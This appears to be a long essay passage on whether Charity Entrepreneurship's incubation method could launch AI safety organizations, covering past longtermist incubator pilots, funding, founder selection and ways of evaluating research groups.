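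It is much harder to say how much credit they deserve. Several leading companies had promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union had issued a code of practice with similar duties two months before Newsom signed, so C₀ in the formula is already high. Suppose 80% of the companies would have complied without the law and 95% do so with it. The law then adds only 0.75 years of full compliance over five years, compared with the 7.9 that LEEP claimed for Malawi. It would add much more if companies later abandoned their promises, which may be the best argument for having it.

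The main obstacle is estimating how much harm a policy prevents. LEEP has only a rough estimate of the harm lead paint does, and its cost figures differ sevenfold between its low and high assumptions about paint's share of lead exposure. Nobody has even a rough estimate of how much harm a published safety framework prevents. The sponsors can show that they changed the law and that companies obey it, but not that anyone is safer.

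LEEP's first step in Malawi, finding an existing rule and checking whether anyone followed it, is probably the part of its method that carries over best. A small group could compare what each AI company has published with what Senate Bill 53 requires, then report any gaps to California's officials. This needs little money, produces results within months and doesn't depend on passing another law. It could also help officials who lack specialist staff, much as LEEP's offer to pay for tests helps regulators without a laboratory. Rethink Priorities and Catalyze Impact have both helped AI governance projects get started, so an incubator could plausibly recruit founders for such a group.

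### The dual-use research idea

For its July and August 2023 program, CE recommended a charity that would have faced similar problems. The charity would have promoted academic guidelines restricting harmful "dual-use" research, meaning research that can do good but that others could misuse, such as experiments that make a virus spread more easily.

It is unclear what became of the idea. Other ideas from the same list became charities, including Healthy Futures Global, which tests pregnant women for syphilis, and Access to Medicines Initiative, which tries to stop clinics in Nigeria from running out of contraceptives.

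A charity for dual-use guidelines would have had some of LEEP's advantages, since a university can adopt a guideline cheaply and other universities can copy it. But scientists disagree about which experiments are too dangerous, and the charity's main benefit would be preventing accidents and attacks, which is hard to measure. In its pilot, Healthy Futures Global raised syphilis testing from 14% of pregnant women to over 96%, and the Philippine government then decided to expand the program nationwide. By contrast, when the seed grant ran out after a year, the founders of a dual-use charity could perhaps have shown donors a few signed guidelines, but no estimate of the harm prevented.

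## Two early attempts to incubate projects against extreme risks

By the end of 2023, two groups had tried to incubate projects against extreme risks, and both had stopped. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project ran from April 2020 to May 2021 and covered AI, biological risks and the effective altruism movement. Longtermists think that improving humanity's long-term future should be a priority. The Existential Security Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, worked on incubation from April to December 2023. It soon narrowed its scope to existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

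People from both groups wrote frank reports afterwards. They were no longer recruiting founders for these programs, so they had less reason to exaggerate their results than AIM has when it recruits applicants.

### A year of pilots

Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project with grants from Open Philanthropy. They spent about $300,000 and two staff-years on several small trials. *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship* (Kagan, Leung and Clifford, 2021) describes each one.

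The longtermist team began with a survey in June 2020. More than 250 current or would-be longtermist entrepreneurs replied, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work, enough to fill one CE cohort. AIM can recruit another cohort a few months later from thousands of applicants, but the longtermist team knew of about 400 interested people in total. One or two cohorts would have used up the experienced ones, even if all of them had been free to take part.

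Many respondents said they lacked money or time, but when the team interviewed 40 people in early 2021, most said money wasn't holding them back. The team concluded that they more often lacked good advisers and a clear structure to work in.

Leung also advised three existing longtermist startups in the summer of 2020. The startups rated the sessions as very useful, but Leung thought they would have had most of the same discussions anyway, and stopped advising them. This was effectively a small accelerator, and it had the usual problem with counterfactual impact. Since participants may rate support highly even when it changes little, the fellows' average rating of 8 (presumably out of 10) for the project's next trial is weak evidence of its impact.

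That trial was a ten-week fellowship in the fall of 2020, the closest that either group came to a CE cohort. Ten people started without a fixed idea, and one dropped out. The other nine ended up as two pairs and five people working alone. They averaged 16 hours a week, or about 160 hours each, roughly half of what a full-time CE participant works in two months. The staff and advisers spent about 1,300 hours on the fellowship, almost as many as the fellows did.

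Each of the seven teams could ask for up to $100,000 at the end. Five applied, and a panel of four evaluators turned down two of them and made three offers:

- Josh Jacobson received $53,000 for six months to research physical ways of protecting lives and raising productivity, such as cleaner air and preparation for nuclear war.
- A team exploring outreach for effective altruism could have $30,000 for three months, but planned to turn it down.
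- The panel invited one person to apply for $16,000 to support a change of career. That person found a job instead.

The panel had more than $300,000 available, so it wasn't short of money. One of the organizers explained in the comments that the panel had offered one recipient more than requested, and that the $16,000 was for a career change instead of the venture its recipient had pitched. The evaluators didn't fully trust the fellows to carry out their plans alone. The organizers later admitted that their enthusiasm had kept them from challenging the fellows enough on the limits of their expertise.

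The fellowship cost about $80,000, less than the $155,000 to $280,000 that AIM probably spends to launch a charity. But it led to one person's six-month research grant, while a CE charity usually starts with two founders and enough money for a year. None of the three offers was clearly for work on AI safety.

In spring 2021 the team reversed the order and started with the ideas. It took 15 from existing lists, most of which described each idea in anything from a sentence to a few paragraphs. For each idea, it looked for a respected effective altruist to be its "patron" and advise its founder. It then approached 50 possible founders, of whom 90% replied and 12 (24%) applied to lead a project that someone else had thought of. The sample is small, but the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy CE's practice of supplying the idea.

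Only one of the 15 ideas reached the stage where a patron assessed candidates. Most of the people the team asked to be patrons were interested at first, but 44% decided it was the wrong time to commit, and 22% became less enthusiastic as they discussed the details. Some ideas turned out to need a research project first, or a wait of several years. Patrons also wanted founders to have continuing support, which the team couldn't promise because it didn't know how long it would exist. So the poor result may be due as much to the incubator's uncertain future as to the quality of the ideas.

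### Do founders need experience first?

The project closed in May 2021, mainly because it had run out of staff. One founder had left the previous fall for a job that seemed more valuable, another chose graduate school, and the third didn't want to continue alone. One of the three also doubted the program's value. Kagan and colleagues concede that some or all of the founders might have stayed if the work had looked more promising.

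They still thought someone should incubate longtermist organizations, but preferred several specialized programs to a general one. For example, people who already knew AI safety would run a "foundry" to develop ideas and launch organizations in that field. They had found few ideas that were both obviously good and ready for a founder. Most of the experts they asked thought the best idea depended on who was available to carry it out.

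They particularly opposed a longtermist version of Y Combinator, because there were only hundreds of potential founders and hardly any ideas for a product that a startup could test and scale quickly. They also worried much more about harm. Investors in a failed startup lose their money, but a badly run longtermist project might do more harm than a good one does good, and could "poison the well" by discouraging later efforts in the same area.

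A reader called An1lam thought these conclusions would put off the people the field needed. If there were plenty of experienced longtermist founders, the field would have less need for a program to help them. As far as An1lam knew, the founders of GiveWell and other successful organizations in the movement hadn't done anything similar before. Y Combinator had also started with a smaller pool of founders and helped to enlarge it.

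An1lam, a reader, considered the fear of harm real but overdone, and wanted funders to ask whether their projects would do good on average instead of avoiding every project that might do harm. An1lam also noticed that the activities Kagan and colleagues valued most, such as research and strategic thinking, were the ones effective altruists already preferred. An incubator could instead push people to try things early and learn from the results.

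Leung agreed that a program shouldn't require a large supply of experienced founders. The team had meant that few people were ready to start a substantial organization immediately, so it favored foundries and communities where others could learn. Leung wanted founders to show that they had thought about the risks of harm and taken reasonable steps to reduce them. A project with a high expected value could then go ahead despite some remaining risk, but Leung still worried more about too little caution than too much. Leung's main objection to the Y Combinator model was that few longtermist ideas suit its usual method of finding a product people want and then growing. An1lam replied that the two agreed more than it had first seemed.

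They agreed on a good deal, but the question of experience remains open. Another commenter pointed out that the founders of Dropbox could become the world's experts on online file storage by working on it, because nobody else knew more. In AI or biology, new founders start behind people who have studied the subject for years. But some CE founders have done well in fields that were new to them, as Aaron Boddy did with shrimp. The fellowship couldn't settle this, because the evaluators offered the fellows so little money that nobody learned what they could have done with a year's funding.

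A commenter who had once warned about accidental harm now thought that being able to shut down a harmful project was usually more important than preventing the harm in the first place. The funders preferred short grants with frequent reviews, which make it easier to shut a project down but also make founding one less attractive. The outreach team, for example, was offered three months of funding but chose work that would do more for its members' careers.

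### From 300 ideas to one launch

The Existential Security Team started from ideas, as AIM does. Its four members had planned to do other research later in 2023 but dropped it in June to concentrate on incubation, according to *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team’s Strategy for 2023* (Snodin, 2023). Ben Snodin, who led the team, now uses the name Benedict Bruckamp.

The team's research resembled a smaller version of AIM's funnel. According to Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*, the team scored ideas on potential impact, cost, risk of harm, neglectedness and ease of piloting. It began with about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19 and took four to the founder search stage. It ran a full search for only one of the four, which became its only external launch. Snodin (2023), in *Incubating AI x-risk projects*, estimates that the work took about 2.5 staff-years,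 including help from Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team, which supports new organizations.

The team also ran an AI advocacy project itself from June, which took another 0.4 staff-years. Snodin thinks it had a positive effect on advocacy but doesn't say how.

Snodin estimated that five similar people could launch about two projects a year. This is the same 2.5 staff-years per launch, so the estimate is extrapolated from a single result and includes no improvement with practice. At AIM's usual salaries of £40,000 to £50,000, that work would cost £100,000 to £125,000, close to the bottom of the £120,000 to £220,000 that AIM probably spends on each charity. The comparison is somewhat biased in Rethink Priorities' favor, since AIM also pays for stipends and travel. Still, the work per launch wasn't obviously excessive, provided that the launch led to something.

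The project aimed to interest university students in US policy careers, where they could work on extreme risks from AI. Rethink Priorities (2023) advertised for one full-time founder or two part-time founders and offered $4,500 to $6,500 a month for full-time work. The pay was higher than CE's stipend for participants, but Rethink Priorities promised support only through an initial pilot. It expected to provide about $65,000 in starting funding, less than half of a typical CE seed grant.

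It chose Coby Joseph, who had started a university-based nonprofit that raised $300,000 for charity, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer with a background in climate and nuclear law. They were to design and run a pilot over four to six months from January 2024. *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, a page on the charitable funding website Manifund, shows a $25,000 grant for the pilot's expenses. Renan Araujo, who made the grant, had been on the team that researched the idea and was going to help oversee the project. Araujo disclosed this, but the grant isn't an independent endorsement.

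The grant application lists the main ways the project might fail. It might not raise enough money, the pilot might achieve little or do harm, and the founders, who had never worked together, might not work well as a team. Rethink Priorities planned to manage the last risk by supervising the project. CE has participants work with several possible partners before choosing one, which is a better way to discover a bad match.

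It's unclear what became of the project. Manifund's page lists the grant as active but gives no results, and apparently nobody has published an account of the pilot. *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* (kierangreig, 2024), published in December, named six of the seven projects that Rethink Priorities had sponsored or incubated that year. None of the six matches the university project's original description, although it could be the seventh or have changed its name.

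Founders Pledge's *Dr Aishwarya Saxena* describes Saxena as a climate researcher there since August 2023 and doesn't mention the project. That isn't conclusive either, because the founders could work part-time. But a successful pilot would probably have left more public evidence, so the project seems unlikely to have become the large-scale program Rethink Priorities had hoped for.

### Why Rethink Priorities stopped

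Before the pilot began, the team had already decided to stop, so the pilot's results can't have been the reason. The launch was a couple of months behind schedule, but Snodin saw this as only a small to moderate sign of weakness. Snodin was also stepping back from the team but says this didn't drive the decision.

Funding was the biggest problem. Funders set a higher bar than Snodin expected, took longer to decide and were especially skeptical of incubators. They told Snodin they weren't sure whether the field needed more projects rather than better existing ones, or whether founders do well with other people's ideas. They also didn't find the team's experience very compelling, and saw no clear reason to think the team would be especially good at finding strong founders.

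A quarter of the people approached in the matching trial were willing to apply with someone else's idea, which partly answers the second doubt but doesn't show that they would have carried the idea out well. The first doubt is harder to answer, because when money is scarce, a new organization is more likely to take funding from an existing one, and the incubator then deserves less credit.

The shortage also made it harder to attract founders. According to Rethink Priorities (2023), the team had asked for money to hire a founder in residence, who would spend 12 months exploring an area and then start a project. Snodin later listed this among the approaches the team hadn't tried. Few candidates in the team's one full search knew much about US policy careers, and sources such as 80,000 Hours suggested fewer strong candidates than Snodin had expected. But the most experienced people may have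 stayed away because the team could offer them little security. Snodin had low confidence in this part of the assessment, which is reasonable after a single search.

The focus on AI narrowed the choice further. A couple of months in, the team had decided to consider only AI projects, because growing public concern seemed to make them more likely to succeed. Snodin still thought this was right. But many of these projects had no product and no quick way to learn whether they were working, so ordinary business experience was less useful. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it. They also needed to be strongly motivated to reduce extreme risks, because the projects could easily do harm.

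The team also kept coming across ideas that didn't need a new organization, such as a research agenda that an existing group could take up. An anonymous commenter agreed that established think tanks could often start a project more easily, because they already had staff, money and a reputation. At least once, the team found that others were already working in an area where its research had suggested a gap.

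Rethink Priorities had more visible success when it helped founders who came to it. In 2024 its Special Projects team supported organizations including the research group Epoch and Hobbhahn's Apollo Research. The team handled their accounts, hiring and legal compliance, while the founders kept control. The projects it sponsored or incubated expected to spend $6.45 million that year. Apollo's chief operating officer said this help let Apollo launch much faster than it could have alone, so Rethink Priorities probably deserves credit for the earlier start, but not for the whole organization.

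### Scoring ideas or asking the experts

The Existential Security Team compared its ideas with a weighted factor model, the method AIM uses to compare countries. Snodin came to think that this wasn't the best choice, and gave four reasons when a reader asked why:

- As Snodin remembered it, the results weren't very different from the team's first impressions.
- The team had scored the projects before it understood very well what each of them involved.
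- The leading people in the field know so much more about it that their views are worth having, despite the risk of bias and groupthink.
- Someone needs a deep understanding of a project to judge whether it should exist and who should run it.

The second and fourth reasons are mostly objections to scoring ideas too early. AIM also scores ideas early, but then studies its finalists at length. The Existential Security Team also wrote longer proposals for its best ideas, and found that they needed far more work than expected before anyone could be confident in them. The first reason could mean either that the scores were useless or that the team's first impressions were good.

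The third reason matters most for AI safety. An incubator that relies on leading experts will probably choose ideas that funders already like, which makes it easier to raise money. But it may miss ideas that those experts have overlooked, and finding them is one of the main benefits of AIM's research. Kagan and colleagues warned against leaving the judgment to experts, because only the incubator's staff know both the idea and the person who wants to carry it out. The two views are compatible if the staff learn from the experts and then decide for themselves, which requires staff who know the field well.

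### How much of CE's method did they test?

Snodin named several approaches that the team hadn't tried but that seemed promising for AI risk, including a CE-style cohort program. The longtermist fellowship had included a cohort and coaching, but not the rest of CE's method.

| | CE | Longtermist fellowship | Matching trial | Existential Security Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Researched in depth | Fellows found their own | Short descriptions from lists | Researched, 19 seriously |
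| Finding a partner | Short projects with several people | Two pairs formed among nine fellows | No cohort | Chosen through a hiring process |
| Participants' time | Full-time, about two months | 16 hours a week for ten weeks | No program | No program before launch |
| First money | About 85% of participants get funded | Three offers to seven teams | None arranged | About $65,000 for one project |
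| Result | About 50 charities | One funded researcher | One idea reached the assessment of founders | One pilot |

The fellowship had a cohort but no researched ideas to give it. The Existential Security Team researched ideas but had no cohort, and neither had a group of donors like the Seed Network that was ready to fund most of the resulting projects. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether the whole method would work for AI safety.

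The numbers are also very small. At CE's funding rate of 85%, three or fewer of seven teams would get an offer only about 1% of the time. The fellowship almost certainly did worse than CE at getting founders funded, but the weaker ideas, the shorter hours and the more cautious funders could each explain why. The Existential Security Team's single launch is even weaker evidence. If launches come at random, one launch in 2.5 staff-years is consistent with a long-run average between one every five months and one every hundred years of staff time.

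Both groups suspected their own inexperience was part of the problem. Kagan and colleagues weren't sure they had the right background to succeed. Snodin's colleagues were mostly generalists with one to five years' experience of work on existential risk. Snodin advised people who want to run an incubator to found something else first, as Savoie had done before starting CE. This advice is plausible, but without a specialist team for comparison, it's impossible to tell how much of the difficulty came from the teams and how much from the field.

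The trials are better evidence about conditions at the time. In 2020 and 2021, hundreds of people were interested in founding something, and some were willing to work on someone else's idea, but funders doubted that these people could manage it alone. In 2023, funding was also scarce. An incubator could run into the same doubts about founders today, but it shouldn't assume that funding is still scarce.

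Snodin expected funding for new AI safety projects to improve significantly within one to two years. As of 2026, that forecast looks broadly right, though perhaps a little early. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders to launch ambitious AI safety projects. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, offers entrepreneurs-in-residence about $150,000 in seed funding through partner funders. This is much like the founder-in-residence program that Snodin's team couldn't pay for.

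Kagan and colleagues thought a funder was the obvious organization to match founders with ideas, and at least one funder has done this. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of an AI governance grantmaking team explains that the team sometimes plans an organization, looks for a founder and then persuades that person to accept its funding. The writer thinks this has worked very well, but it takes much more staff time than waiting for applications. A funder can also promise the founder continuing support, which the longtermist team couldn't do in 2021.

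Rethink Priorities has returned to incubation too. It commissioned Dickens's *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, a review of 34 areas of interest and 77 organizations, partly to find neglected opportunities for new projects. *AI Strategy Team Lead*, a Rethink Priorities job advertisement reposted by Effective Altruism New Zealand, again lists support for incubation among the team's tasks, and this time Rethink Priorities is seeking a senior person to lead the work.

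## Which parts of the method fit technical AI safety research

Rethink Priorities is trying incubation again, but AIM still doesn't work on AI. When Joey Savoie ruled out an AI safety program in October 2023, he gave the staff's low ranking of the cause as the main reason. In *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?*, he also pointed out that others had tried, including Rethink Priorities and the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project. He thought it more interesting to ask why they had produced so little in a field with plenty of money and unused talent. AIM hasn't tested its method on AI safety, so its absence from the field isn't evidence that the method fails there.

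One critic later complained that AIM had entered the crowded for-profit startup field, with Founding to Give, before trying to help AI safety. Others replied that a team has no reason to start with AI safety if none of its members prioritize AI, which seems fair. AIM had suggested a program like Founding to Give in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Tips for people considering starting new incubators*, well before it ran one.

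The position doesn't seem to have changed under Samantha Kagel. Charity Entrepreneurship says the board wanted a chief executive who would bring growth while "retaining the core elements" of AIM. The rounds announced for 2026 covered health, animals, climate and philanthropy, and the first round of 2027 is for animals.

### Savoie's warning to imitators

Savoie mostly advises against copying Charity Entrepreneurship (CE). CE argues that new incubators rarely address what holds good charities back.

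One obstacle is funding after a charity's first year. In Savoie's example, an average charity needs $150,000 for its first year and about $2 million over the next four. Donors readily provide the first sum but not the second, so another incubator's charities would compete with CE's for scarce mid-stage funding. AIM had promising ideas for mental health charities and people keen to found them. It expected donors to pay for the first year but worried about funding after that, and it helped set up a group of mental health donors.

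Excellent founders are also scarce. The best fifth of CE's founders typically produce most of its impact, and Savoie says the selection process has predicted fairly accurately who they will be. He guessed that going from 30 founders a year to 50 might raise CE's total impact by only 20%. On those figures, the 20 extra founders would add, on average, less than a third as much impact each as the first 30.

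Savoie also thinks the ingredients of a good charity multiply rather than add, so a charity that gets nine out of ten big decisions right will often still fail. He therefore warns against a "CE light". His main example is Fortify Health, which turned down an easier project with government support because flour fortification was more cost-effective. One example doesn't establish a general rule, but if he is right, an AI safety incubator that could use only half of CE's method might get much less than half the benefit.

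Savoie's argument about money no longer fits AI safety, where his point about founders matters more. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reported that Coefficient Giving expected to give AI projects about $1 billion from Good Ventures that year but had too few people to judge proposals. For every grantmaker it failed to hire, millions of dollars would probably go unspent for another year. An incubator that could reliably pick good founders would save such a funder's grantmakers time, while one that picked badly would take up more of it.

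### Can someone else supply the idea?

Coefficient Giving sometimes plans an organization before it looks for a founder, much as CE does. But according to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, it then reshapes the project around that person's strengths and views. The gaps it wanted to fill in December 2025 included several technical ones:

- software that helps AI companies detect and block attempts to steal a model
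- tools for spotting dangerous AI behavior in everyday use
- technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

Technical safety projects that build a product are fairly close to CE's ideas, because someone can describe the product and its users before there is a founder. An agenda for basic research, by contrast, consists largely of guesses about which experiments will be informative, and the researchers have to revise those guesses after every result. A founder who took the agenda from a report may not know which parts to give up.

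Coefficient Giving seems to want both to suggest ideas and to let founders follow their own. It has published a list of ideas for Project Tailwind, each endorsed by a grantmaker, but it also expects, in *Build something important*, that "the best founders will bring their own conviction". In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn proposed a compromise in which a new group could spend about a year repeating other people's experiments, extending their agendas or taking on projects that existing groups want to hand over, while developing its own ideas. This would be good training, but work that another group has already planned is the most likely to happen anyway, so the incubator could claim little credit for that year.

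The pace of AI development is another reason not to spend long on a research report. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two. Coefficient Giving has put more effort into creating the projects it wants instead of waiting for applications, partly because it now expects powerful AI sooner. It closed one call for proposals to free up staff.

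Researched ideas will probably go out of date faster as a result, though Coefficient Giving doesn't make that argument. CE took about eight months to research and launch LABRI, its lead battery charity. In that much time, AI agents could learn to run many of the experiments that a new research group was planning to do by hand. Ideas whose value comes from saving researchers' labor will probably go out of date fastest. An outside auditor should stay useful for longer, because its value comes partly from being independent of the companies it audits.

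If an incubator works quickly, it could choose the idea first for tools, audits and security software. For open-ended research, it would do better to choose a problem, as AIM is doing for animals in 2027, and let the founders look for an approach.

### Generalists, researchers and co-founders

CE prefers entrepreneurs to researchers. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* (September 2025), Savoie said that academics had "categorically struggled" in the program while entrepreneurs had done really well. He explained that founders need few research skills because AIM's staff have usually studied the idea in depth already. That reason doesn't apply when the new organization's main product is research.

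The founders who have succeeded in AI safety so far look quite different from CE's. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd names eight successful founders, including Hobbhahn, and says they all work in research-heavy roles. Kidd thinks this is partly because the field gives researchers more status and better pay, which discourages other kinds of founder. If he is right, the list may leave out people who could have succeeded but never tried. Still, someone who can't tell a good experiment from a bad one would probably struggle to lead a research group for long.

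A generalist could lead other kinds of technical organization. Coefficient Giving says it is particularly keen on Project Tailwind applicants with at least one of several strengths, such as expertise in machine learning, experience with security-critical systems, or a record of founding organizations. Someone who has built a company might well run a security project with a technical co-founder. Ambitious Impact has also started a specialist track, because it thought two of its ideas needed founders with particular backgrounds.

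Co-founder matching should therefore carry over fairly well, and may even be more useful than at CE, because the two founders need different skills. Short projects can show whether a researcher and a manager work well together, but not whether the researcher has good judgment about what to study, which may take many months to become clear. Hobbhahn suggests that groups of two to five people work together for half a year, about three times as long as CE's program, with their own funding, before they commit. In December 2026, keesbrinkmans announced a much shorter program, lasting two weeks, for 30 people who want to found AI safety organizations (*Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*, 2026).

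An AI safety incubator would also have trouble learning whom to select. CE can compare its choices with how the charities turned out, but in AI safety, people who know the field well disagree about who is good. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thought it obvious that the typical participant in Kidd's training program, MATS, had become worse over the last few cohorts, and that many participants now couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings and scores on a coding test had risen, and that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in 2022 to about 4% in 2025.

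Kidd and the commenter partly disagree about what participants should be good at. Kidd is glad that participants spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, while the commenter cares little about extra skill in machine learning. The falling acceptance rate doesn't settle the disagreement, since many of the extra applicants may have been unsuitable. An incubator's choice of founders would depend heavily on whose advice it took.

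### Kangaroo care and a new research group

First Embrace, a recent CE charity, plans to set up kangaroo care wards in hospitals in Kano State, Nigeria. The table compares First Embrace with a hypothetical new group that tests AI models or studies how they work inside.

| | First Embrace | New AI research group |
|---|---|---|
| Known before launch | Results of over 20 randomized trials, and roughly what each life saved should cost | Whether the method works in small experiments |
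| Measurable after a year | Babies treated, hours of skin contact, deaths | Problems found in models, use of the group's tools, papers |
| Who could judge it | GiveWell, a health ministry, specialists in newborn care | Other researchers, AI companies, funders |

Ambitious Impact reports that the care raises a small newborn's chance of survival by at least 33%. The founders hope to treat 600 babies in the first year and save 156 lives, at $1,536 per life and $23 per DALY.

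Anyone can check this projection before the charity starts treating babies, and it looks too high. Based on limited data, the founders think that as many as 30% of babies with a low birth weight may die in Nigeria, which would be 180 of the 600. If the care prevents a third of those deaths, it saves about 60 lives. The founders may have applied the 33% to the survival rate instead of the death rate, or counted babies beyond the 600. Saving 60 lives for the same money would cost about $60 per DALY, which is close to the $50 AIM estimated for Ansh's similar work in India and below AIM's 2022 target of $100. So the projection may be too high by a factor of 2.6, but First Embrace would still be a good idea.

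A year later, the charity will know how many babies it has treated and how long their parents held them. If the death rate fell from 30% to 20%, researchers could detect this by comparing the 600 babies with a similar number in other hospitals. They may not need this comparison. If the babies get as much skin contact as those in the trials, an evaluator can use the trials to estimate how many lives the charity saved.

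Suppose a new AI group spends $1 million in a year. If its work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, it saves about 800 lives on average, at $1,250 each, and ranks above First Embrace even on the founders' projection. If the reduction is one in a billion, each life costs $125,000 and the group ranks far below First Embrace. No experiment or expert can tell us which estimate of the reduction is closer to the truth.

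Savoie's approach to uncertainty would remove most such ideas from CE's list. He said he is comfortable with risk but discounts estimates that rest on uncertain models, because he finds effects usually look smaller as the evidence improves. This is probably much of what he meant in 2023 by epistemic skepticism. The rule is sensible when there are well-tested alternatives, but it helps little in choosing between two AI safety ideas, since it discounts both heavily.

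Expert judgment can't easily replace the missing estimate, because experts disagree about whole areas of research. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd lists mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behavior, among the areas where more researchers could do a lot of good. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (May 2026), Braun praised people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research, even if it hadn't worked out. Buck Shlegeris, another founder on Kidd's list, replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been "pretty bad" for AI safety overall, because the people who worked on it could have done something more useful. Even if a new interpretability group published excellent papers for a year, the two founders might still disagree about whether it should exist.

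A group that tests models would be somewhat easier to judge. After a year, an outsider could check whether its tests had revealed deception that a company had missed, whether other researchers had got the same result, and whether the company had fixed the problem before releasing the model. It would be much harder to find out whether the company would have discovered the problem without help, or whether the fix made a catastrophe any less likely.

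An incubator for technical work therefore can't rank its ideas by how much good they do per dollar, as CE does. It could still keep some of CE's discipline by having founders write down, before launch, what they expect to achieve in the first year and what result would make them stop. GiveWell's written forecasts for Fortify Health served a similar purpose.

### Salaries, computing and the next grant

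Hobbhahn suggested in 2023 that funders offer groups of up to five researchers a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, covering salaries, computing and an office. A group of five would need $500,000 to $1.5 million, so a CE seed grant of about $150,000 would fund it for between five weeks and three and a half months.

A smaller group could manage with less, especially if someone else paid for its computing. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download (Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026)). The maximum is about a third of a typical CE seed grant. Hobbhahn thought in 2023 that any group with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train models close to the most advanced ones, so a new group has to work with models that others have built.

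Funders have adapted to these costs. Coefficient Giving describes three sizes of grant for AI safety founders:

| Stage | Amount | Usual period |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed, to test ideas and build a team | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months |
| Seed, to launch and grow | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months |
| Scale, for exceptional founders or proven groups | $20 million to $200 million or more | – |

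The smallest seed grant is as large as the total Savoie thought an average charity would need for its second to fifth years. Founders can also apply for more within three months if their work is going well, without waiting for a year of results.

This is a big change from 2023. Ajeya Cotra was then the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical safety grants, and she commented on *There should be more AI safety orgs* that a new group would not necessarily find it easy to get money. She said that seeding organizations often led to complications, particularly with young founders, so she set a higher bar for funding someone to start one than for funding the same person to do something else. By early 2025, Coefficient Giving was inviting proposals for technical research that ranged from small computing grants to new organizations, with about $40 million to spend over five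 months. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the technical team's grants for all of 2025 at more than $150 million.

So an AI safety incubator wouldn't need to copy the Seed Network, but its organizations would lack the independent evaluation available to CE's charities. GiveWell can assess a health charity that others founded and funded, and publish its reasoning. In technical AI safety, the largest funder also suggests the ideas, recruits the founders and decides whether to give them more money, so it has some reason to think well of projects it helped to create.

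Other funders make their own decisions, but they publish much less of their reasoning than GiveWell. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote that private information had raised doubts about some of the groups that another funder, SFF, had supported. A reader suggested sharing that information with SFF. An incubator could help by paying outside researchers to review its organizations after a year and publishing the results, good or bad.

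Much of the money also depends on the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of funding depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the field's largest individual donors hold much of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. Many groups that started in the same good year for funding would then run out of money at the same time. CE's charities seem less exposed to a single shock because they get money from several kinds of foundation, though Good Ventures supports many of them too.

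### New organizations or bigger ones?

Hobbhahn argues for new organizations partly by comparing AI alignment with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which employed about 130,000 and 400,000 people. Between 100 and 500 people worked full-time on alignment in 2023. If alignment is about as hard, Hobbhahn argues, the field needs to become roughly a thousand times larger, and existing groups can't grow fast enough. The comparison is weak, because most of the people who worked on the bomb built or ran factories. But the field is growing too slowly even for more modest goals. Kidd wants it to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, and at the current rate of 25% a year it would grow about sixfold.

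Hobbhahn also thought that little would be lost if more than half of the new groups failed, because most of the people they hired would otherwise have been unable to work on AI safety and could take what they had learned to another group. This is plausible for junior researchers but not for the people who would lead them. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* (2026) describes "top talent" as the bottleneck to progress. Both claims can be right if the field has many capable researchers but very few people who can direct their work. A failed organization could then waste a year of someone who would have been extremely useful elsewhere.

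The commenter who criticized MATS thought anyone who only wants a larger field should join a big existing group, which can absorb many people. A company that makes something useless loses its customers, but a nonprofit can keep going for years if its donors are mistaken. The commenter therefore wanted founders to have a good understanding of the field's core problems, and expected young people without it to end up making training materials for AI companies. Kidd knew of only two startups like that, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. The commenter replied that such work had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would follow.

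Existing groups could use more money. In reply to Coefficient Giving's appeal for grantmakers, a commenter called Scott listed five organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. If he is right, funders could give $50 million to groups with a track record before anyone needed to found a new one. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that such groups might be looking for other donors, waiting for a review, or planning further work that is worthwhile but not as good as Coefficient Giving's other options. None of these reasons shows that a new group would use the money better.

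Expanding existing organizations is harder than it looks, though. One reader of *There should be more AI safety orgs* used to think that existing groups should just hire more people, but changed their mind after talking to some of them. Large groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and a mistake in one project can damage the reputation of all the others. Another reader worried that many small groups would leak dangerous information or come into conflict, and preferred new teams inside established organizations.

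Nathan Helm-Burger, an experienced machine learning engineer, commented that they had been rejected by many AI safety groups over a year and a half and would love to start one. An incubator might have accepted Helm-Burger, but they later reported that Hobbhahn's post had led to a good position. This is only one case, but it suggests that some people who want to found an organization mainly want colleagues.

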